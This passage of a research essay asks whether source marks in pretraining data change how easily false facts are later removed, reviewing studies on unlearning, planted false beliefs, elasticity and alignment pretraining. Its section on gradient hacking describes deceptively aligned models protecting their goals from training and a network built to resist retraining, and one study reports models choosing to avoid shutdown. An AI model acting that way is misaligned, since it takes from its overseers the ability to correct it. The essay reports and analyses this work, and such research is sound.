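| Five blank tokens, the same on every page | 1 | 47.1 |

The researchers conclude that labels must be fine-grained to help. But the number of values can't be the whole explanation, because 576 categories of topic and format gave no gain, while 26 levels of quality did. The differences are also small, at most one percentage point.

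Two of their results favour organising. The blank tokens contain no information about a page, yet they produced some gain. The model's attention to these tokens also differed between good and poor documents, so it had learned to separate documents by quality from the text alone. In other runs, the label came after the document, too late to affect the model's predictions of the text. With some of these labels, a model trained on 80 billion tokens still matched one trained on 100 billion, probably because learning to predict the label gave the model a better internal summary of the page.

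They also split the address into parts. The domain name alone, which identifies the source, gave an average of 47.2%, about half the gain from the full address. The rest of the address, which often describes the topic, gave 46.9%. A priority for particular sites could come only from the domain name, so it can explain at most part of the gain from addresses.

Another weakness is that Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found no gain over ordinary training when they tried MeCo's own schedule. They say differences in data, models and test software may explain this. Their own gain from addresses appeared when the prompt contained five worked examples and nearly vanished when it contained only the question.

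### Labels with nothing to prioritise

An experiment with artificial languages suggests why the length of the prompt matters. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of symbols from 32 grammars, which differed in five either-or choices of rules. Labels at the start of a training sequence revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether it could complete the sequence grammatically.

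Given five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, the model trained with three labels succeeded 7% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never succeeded. Given 25 symbols, their success rates were 82%, 88% and 83%, respectively. Probes of the models' activations suggested that the failures with five symbols occurred because models that had relied on fuller labels could not identify the grammar from a short opening.

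None of the 32 grammars is a better source than the others, so a model has nothing to prioritise. The labels still made the models much worse on short prompts and slightly better on some longer ones. Labelled pretraining can therefore improve performance without a learned priority, and a loss on short questions is not enough to rule one out.

### Marks that pretrained models already respond to

More direct evidence comes from fine-tuning a pretrained model on conflicting facts in different styles. Besides their fictional newspapers, Li and colleagues tested features of text that a model could have learned about only in pretraining. They gave each invented person five biographies in one style and five in another, with different details in each style. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the version written like a novel in 63.9% of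 comparisons (50% would mean no preference). It also preferred newspaper style to social-media style (60.7%) and correct spelling to poor spelling (59.5%). It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports.

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not simply favouring text that resembled the test. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, as IML did.

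The preference for newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones looks much more like a learned priority than an effect of clearer prose. Newspaper prose may be easier to learn from; one of the novel-style biographies, for example, begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803". But when Li and colleagues added biographies in a neutral style that supported the two versions equally often, the preference disappeared, and when nine in ten of the added biographies supported the novels, it reversed. An advantage due only to clear prose should have been harder to remove. The researchers did not have the resources to test the preference's origin by pretraining models on different data.

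*Believe It or Not* reports contrary evidence. The researchers took documents that taught a model a false fact and had another model rewrite them to mention well-known institutions, invented institutions or none. The model adopted the falsehood equally strongly in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

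The two findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues used two conflicting versions of a fact, with five documents each, whereas these false facts had no conflicting version in the new data. The main experiments in *Believe It or Not* also used 40,000 documents per fact, though beliefs usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000. With that much repetition, a modest effect of the source would be hard to detect. The rewriting also changed the names within the documents but not the type of document, and pretraining may teach a model more about formats than about institutions.

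### Judging a source in the prompt

Asking the model which sources it trusts would be a poor substitute for these experiments. The answer would provide little evidence about training, because the source of a training document is usually absent when someone later asks the question.

Models often fail to act on their own judgements about sources, even when the documents are in the prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the styles of sources from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, each with a matching address. It instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if necessary. When the only relevant document was in the style of 4chan, GPT-4o repeated the document's answer 99.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, did so 37% of the time.

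The models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When *Britannica* contradicted 4chan, GPT-4o was wrong about 10% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 1%. All the models could say which sources were better when asked, so the failures came from not using that knowledge. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds a similar gap between the preferences models state and those they act on, although it also finds that models favour credible sources when documents in the prompt conflict. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes the Learn2Discern benchmark, which separates misjudging a source from failing to use a correct judgement.

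Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that part of the problem is pretraining on text without source labels, which forces models to rely on superficial features of style. They suggest that pretraining with addresses might help. This is plausible, but a model could be gullible about its prompt and still have a strong learned priority, or the reverse, so a developer has to test for each separately.

### A check on a particular model

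To test for a learned priority, a developer could teach the model the same new facts under different natural marks. The facts should be impossible to guess, such as the founding years and first directors of several hundred invented organisations. The developer writes each set of facts as an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a forum post, and in an invented format that the model has never seen, which serves as the neutral tag.

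The marks must have appeared in the model's pretraining data. For most models that means layout and tone, because a bare address at the top of a page would be unfamiliar. Each organisation should appear in only one format per run and change format between runs, so that no format is consistently paired with easier facts. Each format should also be repeated equally often and appear at the same positions in the training order.

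The developer then mixes these documents into ordinary text, continues training, and tests the model after one, three, ten and thirty repetitions. Testing only at the end could miss the effect, since enough repetition may teach the model every version perfectly. The questions should be neutrally worded and mention no source, and some should require the model to use the fact, for example by working out an organisation's age in a given year. It makes sense to ask each question both alone and after a few worked examples, given the results on prompt length.

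, Presenting two conflicting facts about the same organisation, each in a different format, would probably make a weak preference easier to see. But it would show only which version the model gives, so it can't replace the comparison with the neutral format.

If a gap appears, the developer still has to rule out that encyclopedia entries are simply clearer. Using Li and colleagues' method of erasing a preference, the developer can train a copy of the model on extra data in which forum posts agree with other documents as often as encyclopedia entries do, then repeat the test with new organisations. If the gap closes, it probably depended on how often documents in each format had agreed with others in earlier training. If it stays the same, the encyclopedia format is probably easier to learn from.

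## What a learned priority predicts about removal

If this test shows that a model learns more from encyclopedia entries than from pages in the neutral format, a false encyclopedia entry could be harder or easier to remove, depending on the method. Corrections in another format may work slowly, but training in reverse on the entry itself could work faster than it would on a neutral page. Training in reverse is possible only if the developer still has the entry.

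A learned priority could delay removal in four ways. The false content may start out stronger. Corrections may have less effect because they lack the usefulness indicator. The priority may outlast the content, so a few new copies of the page restore the error. Finally, the content may stay in the weights without affecting ordinary answers, so developers think it is gone.

### Who has made the argument

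Nobody appears to have explicitly made this argument in print. The first version of the IML paper, *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), discusses what models might learn and how they might come to reason, but not whether anyone could later remove that knowledge. The impact statement in the 2024 conference version comes closer. It warns that attackers could poison a model with data that looks consistent, and it suggests leaving some information out of training, such as facts about how developers evaluate and monitor models. Both are reasons to keep content out of a model, but neither the main text nor the appendices claim that such content would be hard to remove.

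The review *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shares an author, David Krueger, with the IML paper, but cites that paper only on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It says, without a citation, that models may become resistant to later changes after repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining. This claim concerns earlier attempts at removal, not marks on the data. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) says that unsafe patterns from pretraining are hard to remove, but does not link this to a learned priority either.

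### How far one document shifts an answer

The argument rests on the effect that a training step on one text has on the loss for another. Let Q be the question about the WHO's founding year together with the false answer "1949", so that a lower loss on Q means a stronger error. If g_D and g_Q are the gradients for a document D and for Q, a small step on D has this effect:

change in loss on Q ≈ (−η g_D) · g_Q = −η g_D·g_Q

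A learned priority means that g_D·g_Q is larger when D carries the mark, as it was for the reliable tag in the IML experiment.

As an invented example, suppose η is 0.1 and the dot product is 0.4 for a marked page and 0.1 for an unmarked one. Each step on the marked page then lowers the loss on the false answer by 0.04, so ten steps lower it by 0.40, compared with 0.10 for ten steps on the unmarked page. If the model initially gave "1949" a probability of 20%, it would give it about 30% after the marked page and 22% after the unmarked one.

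Suppose that pages with the correct date have dot products of the same size but the opposite sign. A marked correction raises the loss on the false answer by 0.04 and an unmarked one by 0.01, so undoing the marked page's effect takes 40 unmarked corrections but only 10 marked ones. In the last column of the table, the developer instead runs the training step backwards on the false page itself.

| False page | Fall in loss after ten steps | Unmarked corrections needed | Marked corrections needed | Reversed steps needed |
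|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 0.40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Unmarked | 0.10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

### Stronger errors and weaker corrections

With either kind of correction, the marked error takes four times as many steps to undo as the unmarked one, entirely because the marked error starts out stronger. If the model had trained on the unmarked page 40 times instead of ten, the two errors would be equally strong and would need the same number of corrections.

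The discount on unmarked corrections therefore slows the correction of every error, marked or unmarked, whatever its source. If a developer needs 40 corrections to undo ten exposures, the difference is due to the format of the corrections, though the developer might blame the source of the false page.

A developer could write the corrections as encyclopedia entries, but this works only if the developer knows which features the model responds to and the unwanted content has a replacement.

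It is also unclear which corrections a model would discount. If the two-stage result with the never-seen tag extends to corrections, an unfamiliar format might work as well as the marked one, and only formats with a poor record, such as forum posts, would work badly. The single-run result suggests instead that an unfamiliar format would work less well than the marked one.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related question, how models respond to claims with a stated source, though reading these claims does not change a model's weights. It found that models did not update more for reliable sources. The size of the update had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. In a related analysis that used the models' own estimates of reliability, the correlation was 0.46. If training worked the same way, a developer would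 have to find out which formats the model favours, since the most reputable format might not be among them.

Labelling a source may have little effect either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt gave a "predictor's" answer and stated how often the predictor was right. Both models in this test, one Gemma and one Qwen, moved substantially towards the predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was 0%. So a heading such as "verified correction" might add little to a corrective page unless earlier training had paired that heading with useful content.

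### Why a priority could make removal easier

The main objection to the claim comes from the same formula. A reversed step adds η g_D to the weights instead of subtracting it, so it raises the loss on Q by about η g_D·g_Q, which is as much as the original step lowered it. So ten reversed steps undo ten ordinary ones, whether or not the page has the mark.

If the two errors start at equal strength, the priority helps the developer remove the marked one. In the example, the marked error reaches a shift of 0.40 after 10 steps and the unmarked one after 40, and reversing each error takes as many steps as learning it did. So if "harder to remove" is defined by comparing equally strong errors, gradient ascent should work better on the marked one.

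The advantage may also extend to related questions. A model can recite an unmarked page without using it much in its answers, so reversed steps on that page might make the model worse at reciting it but hardly change its answer about the WHO's age in 1958. The same steps on a marked page should change both the recitation and the answer.

This objection assumes that the developer has the false page with its mark intact. Suppose the forget set contains only the bare sentence, without the encyclopedia's layout or address, and the sentence's dot product with the question is 0.1. Each reversed step undoes only 0.01, and removing the marked error takes 40 steps instead of 10. This prediction should be easy to test by running the same unlearning method with and without the marks in the forget set. A developer who knows the false claim but cannot find the page would have to guess its format.

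Greater starting strength therefore does not hinder a developer who can reverse the original training steps. The lower weight given to corrections still matters if the developer can neither reverse those steps nor reproduce the mark. The objection does not apply to the other two routes.

### Why removed content could return quickly

Ten reversed steps return the false answer to its original loss but may not change the priority. If the priority is unchanged, the dot product is still 0.4 the next time the model trains on a copy of the marked page, and the loss again falls by 0.04 per step. A model with no priority for that format would take four times as long to relearn the error. Relearning could happen in practice because developers may later train the model on newer web pages, and the false entry may still be online.

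A removed error can return quickly even if the removal was complete. The retrained baseline has the same priority, so it would learn the error just as quickly. A relearning test on marked pages therefore needs a comparison model with the same priority, because even perfect removal would look like a failure if the comparison model lacked it.

The developer can tell the two explanations apart by repeating the relearning test with unmarked pages. If both marked and unmarked pages bring the error back faster than they do in the retrained baseline, some of the content probably survived. If only marked pages bring it back quickly, and they do so in the baseline too, the learned priority is the more likely explanation.

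The priority itself would probably survive the removal, because it depends on how often marked pages have been right, and one bad page among many thousands of good ones hardly changes that record. A large set of corrections that contradicted marked pages might weaken the priority, but the model might then also learn less from the good pages that share the mark. Nobody seems to have measured how long a learned priority lasts under either remedy.

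### Why stored content could look removed

The formula measures only a document's effect on Q, so the document can leave traces in the weights that the formula does not measure. The IML experiment gives some reason to expect such traces, because the model could reproduce definitions that it seldom used in its answers. Suppose a remedy worked by making the model treat the false WHO page like an unreliable one. The model would answer "1948", and the developers would conclude that the error had gone, although the false date was still in the weights.

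If selective retrieval happens at all, however, the *unmarked* error would be more worrying before any remedy is applied, because it could pass an ordinary check and surface later. The marked error shows up in the model's answers, where developers can find it.

One experiment shows how an ordinary check could miss something like a learned priority. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion weights on multiple-choice questions in which the annotation "(Reward: 5)" always stood beside the correct option. Without annotations, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the test questions correctly on average. When the researchers moved the annotation to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the annotation made little difference.

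The result shows that a model can depend heavily on a mark and still do well on tests that omit it. To check that the WHO error is gone, a developer should therefore ask the question both in plain wording and below an encyclopedia's heading or web address. Because the annotation was in the prompt, the result isn't evidence that marks change how much a model learns from a document.

### Where the approximation fails

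A reversed step does not retrace the original one exactly, because the gradient has changed slightly in the meantime. After one ordinary step on D and one reversed step, the weights differ from their starting values by about

−η² H_D g_D

where H_D, the *Hessian* of the loss on D, records how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. With η at 0.1, η² is only 0.01, so a single pair of steps leaves little behind. The remainders can add up over many steps, though, and they tend to be larger when the gradient is longer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured longer gradients for definitions with the reliable tag, so reversal may be less exact for marked documents. Whether the remainder strengthens or weakens the error depends on the model.

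The dot products also change as the model learns. The gradient a token produces is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. This factor is 0.99 when "1949" has a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 99%. If the model is nearly certain of the false date, gradient ascent has almost no effect at first. A correction starts with a much larger gradient because it trains the model on "1948", which has a low probability. Given equal repetition, a marked error would reach near-certainty sooner than an unmarked one, so gradient ascent could start more slowly on it. This would count against the objection, at least in the early steps.

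The symmetry also depends on timing, and is closest when the reversed steps come straight after the original ones. If the model trained on the false page early in pretraining, billions of tokens may have followed, and the page's gradient at the end of pretraining can be very different from its original gradient. The model may also have learned other things that depend on the error, such as the date of an anniversary.

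Real training programs rarely take the plain step in the formula, either. The IML experiments used Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales the gradient according to the size of recent gradients. A longer gradient then does not produce a proportionally longer step, and the same page may have a different effect in reverse. Counts like those in the table would therefore be unreliable even if someone had measured the dot products.

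Finally, the formula describes the loss only near the current weights. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* says that researchers have a poor understanding of why large language models resist forgetting. It cites evidence that model size is partly responsible, and that transformers, the architecture of most language models, forget less than other designs. Fine-tuning may also leave a model in the same *basin*, a region of low loss determined by pretraining, though the studies suggesting this used vision models or fairly small language models. Such a basin could make content hard to remove even if a few dot products suggested that removal would be easy, but there seems to be no evidence that it would make marked content harder to remove than unmarked content.

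### Why this is not gradient hacking

The idea that training can make a model resist later training may sound like *gradient hacking*. The post *Gradient hacking* uses this term for a model that purposely acts so that gradient descent changes it in a particular way. The model is deceptively aligned, which means it has a different goal from the one its developers intended and hides this by behaving well in training. It might, for example, check whether its goal is still intact and perform very badly if not. Any small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so training would not change the goal.

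A model can learn to prioritise some data without having a goal or knowledge that it is being trained, since even the small image classifier showed IML. If a false page has more influence because it looks like an encyclopedia entry, the extra influence is a side effect of earlier training, and the model need not do anything to protect the page.

The IML paper does raise a more speculative worry, closer to gradient hacking. A model might internalise functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that encourages agents to cooperate with others like them. It might then predict the current text less well to make future text easier to predict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and do not test it.

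*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that gradient descent leaves such a model almost no room to protect itself. Each step adjusts every weight at once, according to how much that weight contributes to the loss. If one part of a network makes the output worse, the step weakens that part along with its inputs, its outputs and whatever relies on it. The essay adds that gradient descent responds only to the slope at the current weights, so a model can't protect a part of itself by lowering the loss earlier or later. Nor can it do so by failing suddenly when that part is changed, because training would trigger the failure and then remove it.

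The essay's author tried to build small gradient hackers by hand and failed. A commenter on the original post had a similar experience after training a network that read handwritten digits to mistake one digit for another, with gradients of zero on the digits involved, hoping the fault would survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning repaired it, though the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this.

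Conjecture's argument applies to parts of a network that raise the training loss, which a learned priority need not do. In the IML experiment, the priority helped the model in Stage 1 and barely raised the loss in Stage 2, so there was little training pressure to remove it. A priority can persist even though its past usefulness doesn't affect gradient descent updates, because later steps start from weights that earlier training shaped.

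The argument applies much better to the false date itself. Once the training data includes corrections, the error raises the loss, so training can change every weight that contributes to the error. Enough corrective training should then remove the error from the answers the corrections cover. On this view, a learned priority could change how many steps the correction takes, but could not prevent it indefinitely.

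Conjecture also lists exceptions, some of which don't require a goal. For instance, a harmful component can survive for a long time where the loss is almost flat, and gradient clipping, a common practice that caps the size of each update, can slow its removal. Content that affects none of the training examples gets no gradient, so an error that the model stores but never uses could outlast any number of corrections.

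In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) produced an extreme case by training a small network, which had no goals, to resist retraining. Its last hidden layer output zero for every input, which blocked the gradient to the layers before it. But the network could then output only a constant, so this method could not protect a fact that the model still used in its answers.

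## Correcting the content by further training

Corrective training can probably change any answer that the corrections cover. A developer still needs to know how much training this takes, and whether the correction will last after the model is trained on other data. Researchers have studied both questions, but almost always without a usefulness indicator. Most of their experiments vary when the model was trained on the content, how much of it there was, or what form it took.

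### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

A model that only repeats a false claim should be easier to correct than one that reasons from it. *Believe It or Not* introduces *belief depth* to distinguish them. Belief depth has three measures: generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it), robustness (whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument), and internal representations (whether the model's activations for the false claim resemble those for true ones).

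The researchers planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they trained the model on equal numbers of invented documents and ordinary web pages. One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of bakeries' maintenance spending. The trained models usually relied on the false fact in such tasks, unless it was very implausible.

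Most of the beliefs also persisted when challenged. Telling the model in the prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its belief only slightly. When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, the trained models mostly kept their position and often argued back with details from the invented documents. Letting a Qwen model write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering did not make it more likely to reject the planted facts.

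Training implanted plausible falsehoods, such as a news report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, much more deeply than implausible ones. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In a smaller Llama model, probes trained to separate planted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods. They missed every invented event dated after the end of the model's original training data, and three of the five dated shortly before it. The WHO error probably belongs with the plausible falsehoods, because a founding date that is wrong by one year doesn't conflict with general knowledge.

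However, all these challenges were made in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. A model could keep asserting a false date through four rounds of argument and still lose that belief after a few training steps on the correct date, so belief depth does not measure persistence under corrective training. The study also did not include a usefulness indicator. Each document began with a short tag, which helped stop the model from raising the false fact in unrelated conversations, but the tag had not previously appeared with useful text.

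A later experiment suggests that models hold beliefs from training more firmly than beliefs from a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on invented documents with the matching false fact in its prompt. The trained model believed facts in its prompt more than an ordinary model does, but it still gave up those beliefs more easily in argument than models trained directly on 10,000 documents about a single fact gave up theirs. Putting the correct date in the prompt may therefore be a weak remedy for an error the model learned in training.

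### Does confidence protect a belief?

If implausible facts are harder to plant, a model might also resist correction when it is very sure of an error. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested whether confident beliefs are harder to shift. Its author trained Llama models with three and eight billion weights on three implausible claims, including a set of wrong baking instructions. A probe converted the model's activations on a statement into a probability that the statement was true. In the larger model, training raised the probability for the baking claim from 0.09 to 0.47.

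The author also tracked 360 measurements of other statements, most of them consequences of the false claims or negations of those consequences. Confident beliefs moved more than uncertain ones, with statements whose probability started near 0 rising the most and those near 1 falling the most. The correlation between starting probability and change was −0.67 for the consequences and −0.39 for the negations.

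Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a probability near 0 has little room to fall. But unrelated control statements showed no such trend, so random noise probably doesn't explain all of it. A bigger problem is that training on falsehoods weakened the distinction between true and false in general. In the larger model, the average gap between obviously true and obviously false statements was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. That alone may have moved some beliefs towards the middle.

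The two studies are compatible. A model's prior knowledge affected how well a planted belief survived scrutiny, but it did not prevent training from changing what the model believed. This fits the earlier point that a correction starts with a large gradient when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. So a model that is nearly certain of "1949" need not be hard to correct. Neither study tested this directly, since both planted falsehoods and neither then trained the model on the truth.

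### Elasticity

A correction that works at first may still fade. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are *elastic*, meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They divide elasticity into *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and *rebound*, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly when later training works against the fine-tuning.

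Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter storage. The model has limited capacity and must use one compression scheme for all its training data. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences and assume that a model can capture only the upper layers of the tree. When several datasets share the scheme, the probability of each branch is an average weighted by size:

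shared probability = Σ (probability in dataset i × size of dataset i) / Σ (size of dataset i)

The largest dataset dominates this average. Now suppose that a model has a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small corrective dataset D₂, and that someone adds a still smaller dataset D₃ on another subject. The theorem says that the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁, by a factor proportional to

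k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

With a trillion tokens of pretraining and ten million tokens of corrections, k is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the size of each dataset corresponding to the stiffness of its spring. When someone pulls on the pair, nearly all the stretching happens in the weaker spring, which represents the corrections.

Elasticity could help the developer correct the WHO error. If most pretraining pages give the correct year, a model that drifts back towards its pretraining will drift towards "1948". Elasticity could undo the correction only if the error was common in pretraining. The theory also doesn't account for a usefulness indicator, because it includes only the amount of data. One could extend it by counting each marked document as several, but nobody seems to have tried this.

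### Testing resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward training) and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (inverse training). Across three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies, inverse training had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. Ji and colleagues conclude that it is easier to return a model to an earlier state than to move it to a later one.

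The comparison has a weakness because the two directions use different target texts. If the earlier copies gave more predictable answers, the loss on those answers would be lower even for a model with no tendency to return to its earlier behaviour. A stronger test would measure how many training steps each copy needs to match the other's behaviour on the same questions.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained state. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round directly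 trained the opposite behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model returns to its pretrained state when it trains on something unrelated.

A more basic limit is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. It therefore does not account for the order of training, which distinguishes a correction from the error it corrects. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about the distribution of the data as the main theoretical limitation, and they lacked the resources to test elasticity across a full course of pretraining and fine-tuning.

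Two studies from 2026 develop the idea. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* replaces the compression argument with an account of two competing forces, one from the new training data and one that pulls the model back. Its experiments add a third stage, which trains the model on the original fine-tuning data again.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested which later training examples cause unwanted behaviour to return. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Qwen model on different selections of 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 harmless instruction-following examples. Before fine-tuning, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples with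 gradients near the median size. The large-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model. Many of these examples were short-answer tasks, a very different format from the model's usual long replies.

It is less clear whether those gradients point back towards the pretrained weights. Bach and colleagues found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and only in the final layer. The practical suggestion is that a developer who has just corrected a model avoid examples with unusually long gradients in the next round of training. None of this work on elasticity involved a usefulness indicator, and nearly all of it concerned behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, not facts.

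### Early exposure

Elasticity depends on how much data a model has seen. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, show that it also matters when the model sees the data. They pretrained versions of a small model, with 135 million weights, on about ten billion tokens of web text. During pretraining, different versions also saw none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a collection of texts about music, once. They then trained each version on the music collection until it stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of chemistry.

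After the music stage, all the versions did about equally well on music, so a developer comparing them at that point would have seen almost no difference. After the chemistry stage, the versions with more early exposure had kept more of what they had learned.

The versions with early exposure had also been trained on more text about music in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained every version on the music collection exactly once, dividing it in different proportions between pretraining and the later music stage. Moving music into pretraining now made the model worse at music right after the music stage, because that stage had less data, but the model was still better at music after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also helped when the researchers used other subjects, and in a model with one billion weights.

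They explain the result with a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Such a network learns strong patterns first and may never learn weak ones. Patterns that occur only in music have no strength if pretraining contains no music. If music makes up a share α of the data and a pattern has strength β within the music, the pattern's effective strength is αβ. The network learns the pattern once αβ is high enough, so a small share of music can be enough.

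In this simple network, a pattern that is entirely absent after pretraining stays absent. If the network has no music-only patterns, later training on music has to change patterns that other subjects also use, and training on chemistry overwrites those changes. A network with early exposure to music can store some of what it learns in music-only patterns, which get no gradient from chemistry.

This would protect the WHO error against training on chemistry, but probably not against corrections, since pages about the WHO's founding would produce gradients on the same patterns as the error. The experiment studied forgetting through neglect and had no usefulness indicator, but it gives developers a reason to find out *when* a false page entered the training data before blaming its format. It also suggests that a correction would last longer if some of it were already in the next model's pretraining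 data.

### The last data before fine-tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran an experiment with a similar design that comes closer to the strict claim, in which both versions start at equal strength. They made six copies of a one-billion-weight model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same fine-tuning to teach them to refuse harmful requests.

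At that point the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. The researchers then gave each copy the same further training with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs rewarded helpfulness, and refusals declined as a side effect. Refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy whose earlier training had ended with web text, and by 24.0 in the copy that had ended with safety text.

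The difference also appeared when Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach the two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. The same contrast appeared in a Pythia model, although its two copies started from different levels of refusal.

The order of training mattered a great deal. Two more copies of the model were trained on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points each copy's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

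| Order of reading | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The compression theorem cannot account for this result, because both copies trained on the same data in the same amounts.

The protection fades as the final reading becomes a smaller part of the whole. In this comparison the researchers kept it at 500 million tokens and started from later points in pretraining. (The first figure differs slightly from the one above because it includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.)

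| Earlier pretraining | Final reading as a share of it | Points of refusal saved |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 4.5 points. The trend still suggests that placing one false page, or even a few thousand, near the end of a large model's training data would make the content only slightly harder to correct.

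Some of the saved refusals were undesirable, since the safety copy also refused more harmless requests. The copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier.

Lu and colleagues show that two models can look the same on ordinary tests and still respond differently to the same training. A developer could therefore start with a marked and an unmarked error of equal strength and still find that one outlasts the other. But in this study, the subject and position of the text caused the difference, and there was no usefulness indicator. Text that discussed rules for AI behaviour gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

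### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether pretraining effects survive later training. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

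The researchers then asked each model, acting as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered data did so 31% of the time. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised the rate to 51%, while adding documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. The documents about good behaviour lowered the rate nearly as much on questions about situations that the researchers had deliberately left out of them.

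All the models then received identical fine-tuning on more than two million conversations, followed by preference training. Afterwards, the difference from pretraining was smaller but still present. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with good documents.

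Extra documents about bad behaviour had a different effect. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about a bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. In other versions of the experiment, where the documents came near the end of pretraining, the increase in bad behaviour survived fine-tuning. The documents' effect can therefore last or reverse depending on when they appear in training, so we can't safely infer from the good documents that the effects of harmful ones last equally well.

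The fine-tuning was not a direct correction either, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned an AI's own conduct. The researchers also had the resources for only one pretraining run of each kind. The invented documents ranged from research papers to science fiction, but the study did not compare these formats, so it gives no evidence on usefulness indicators.

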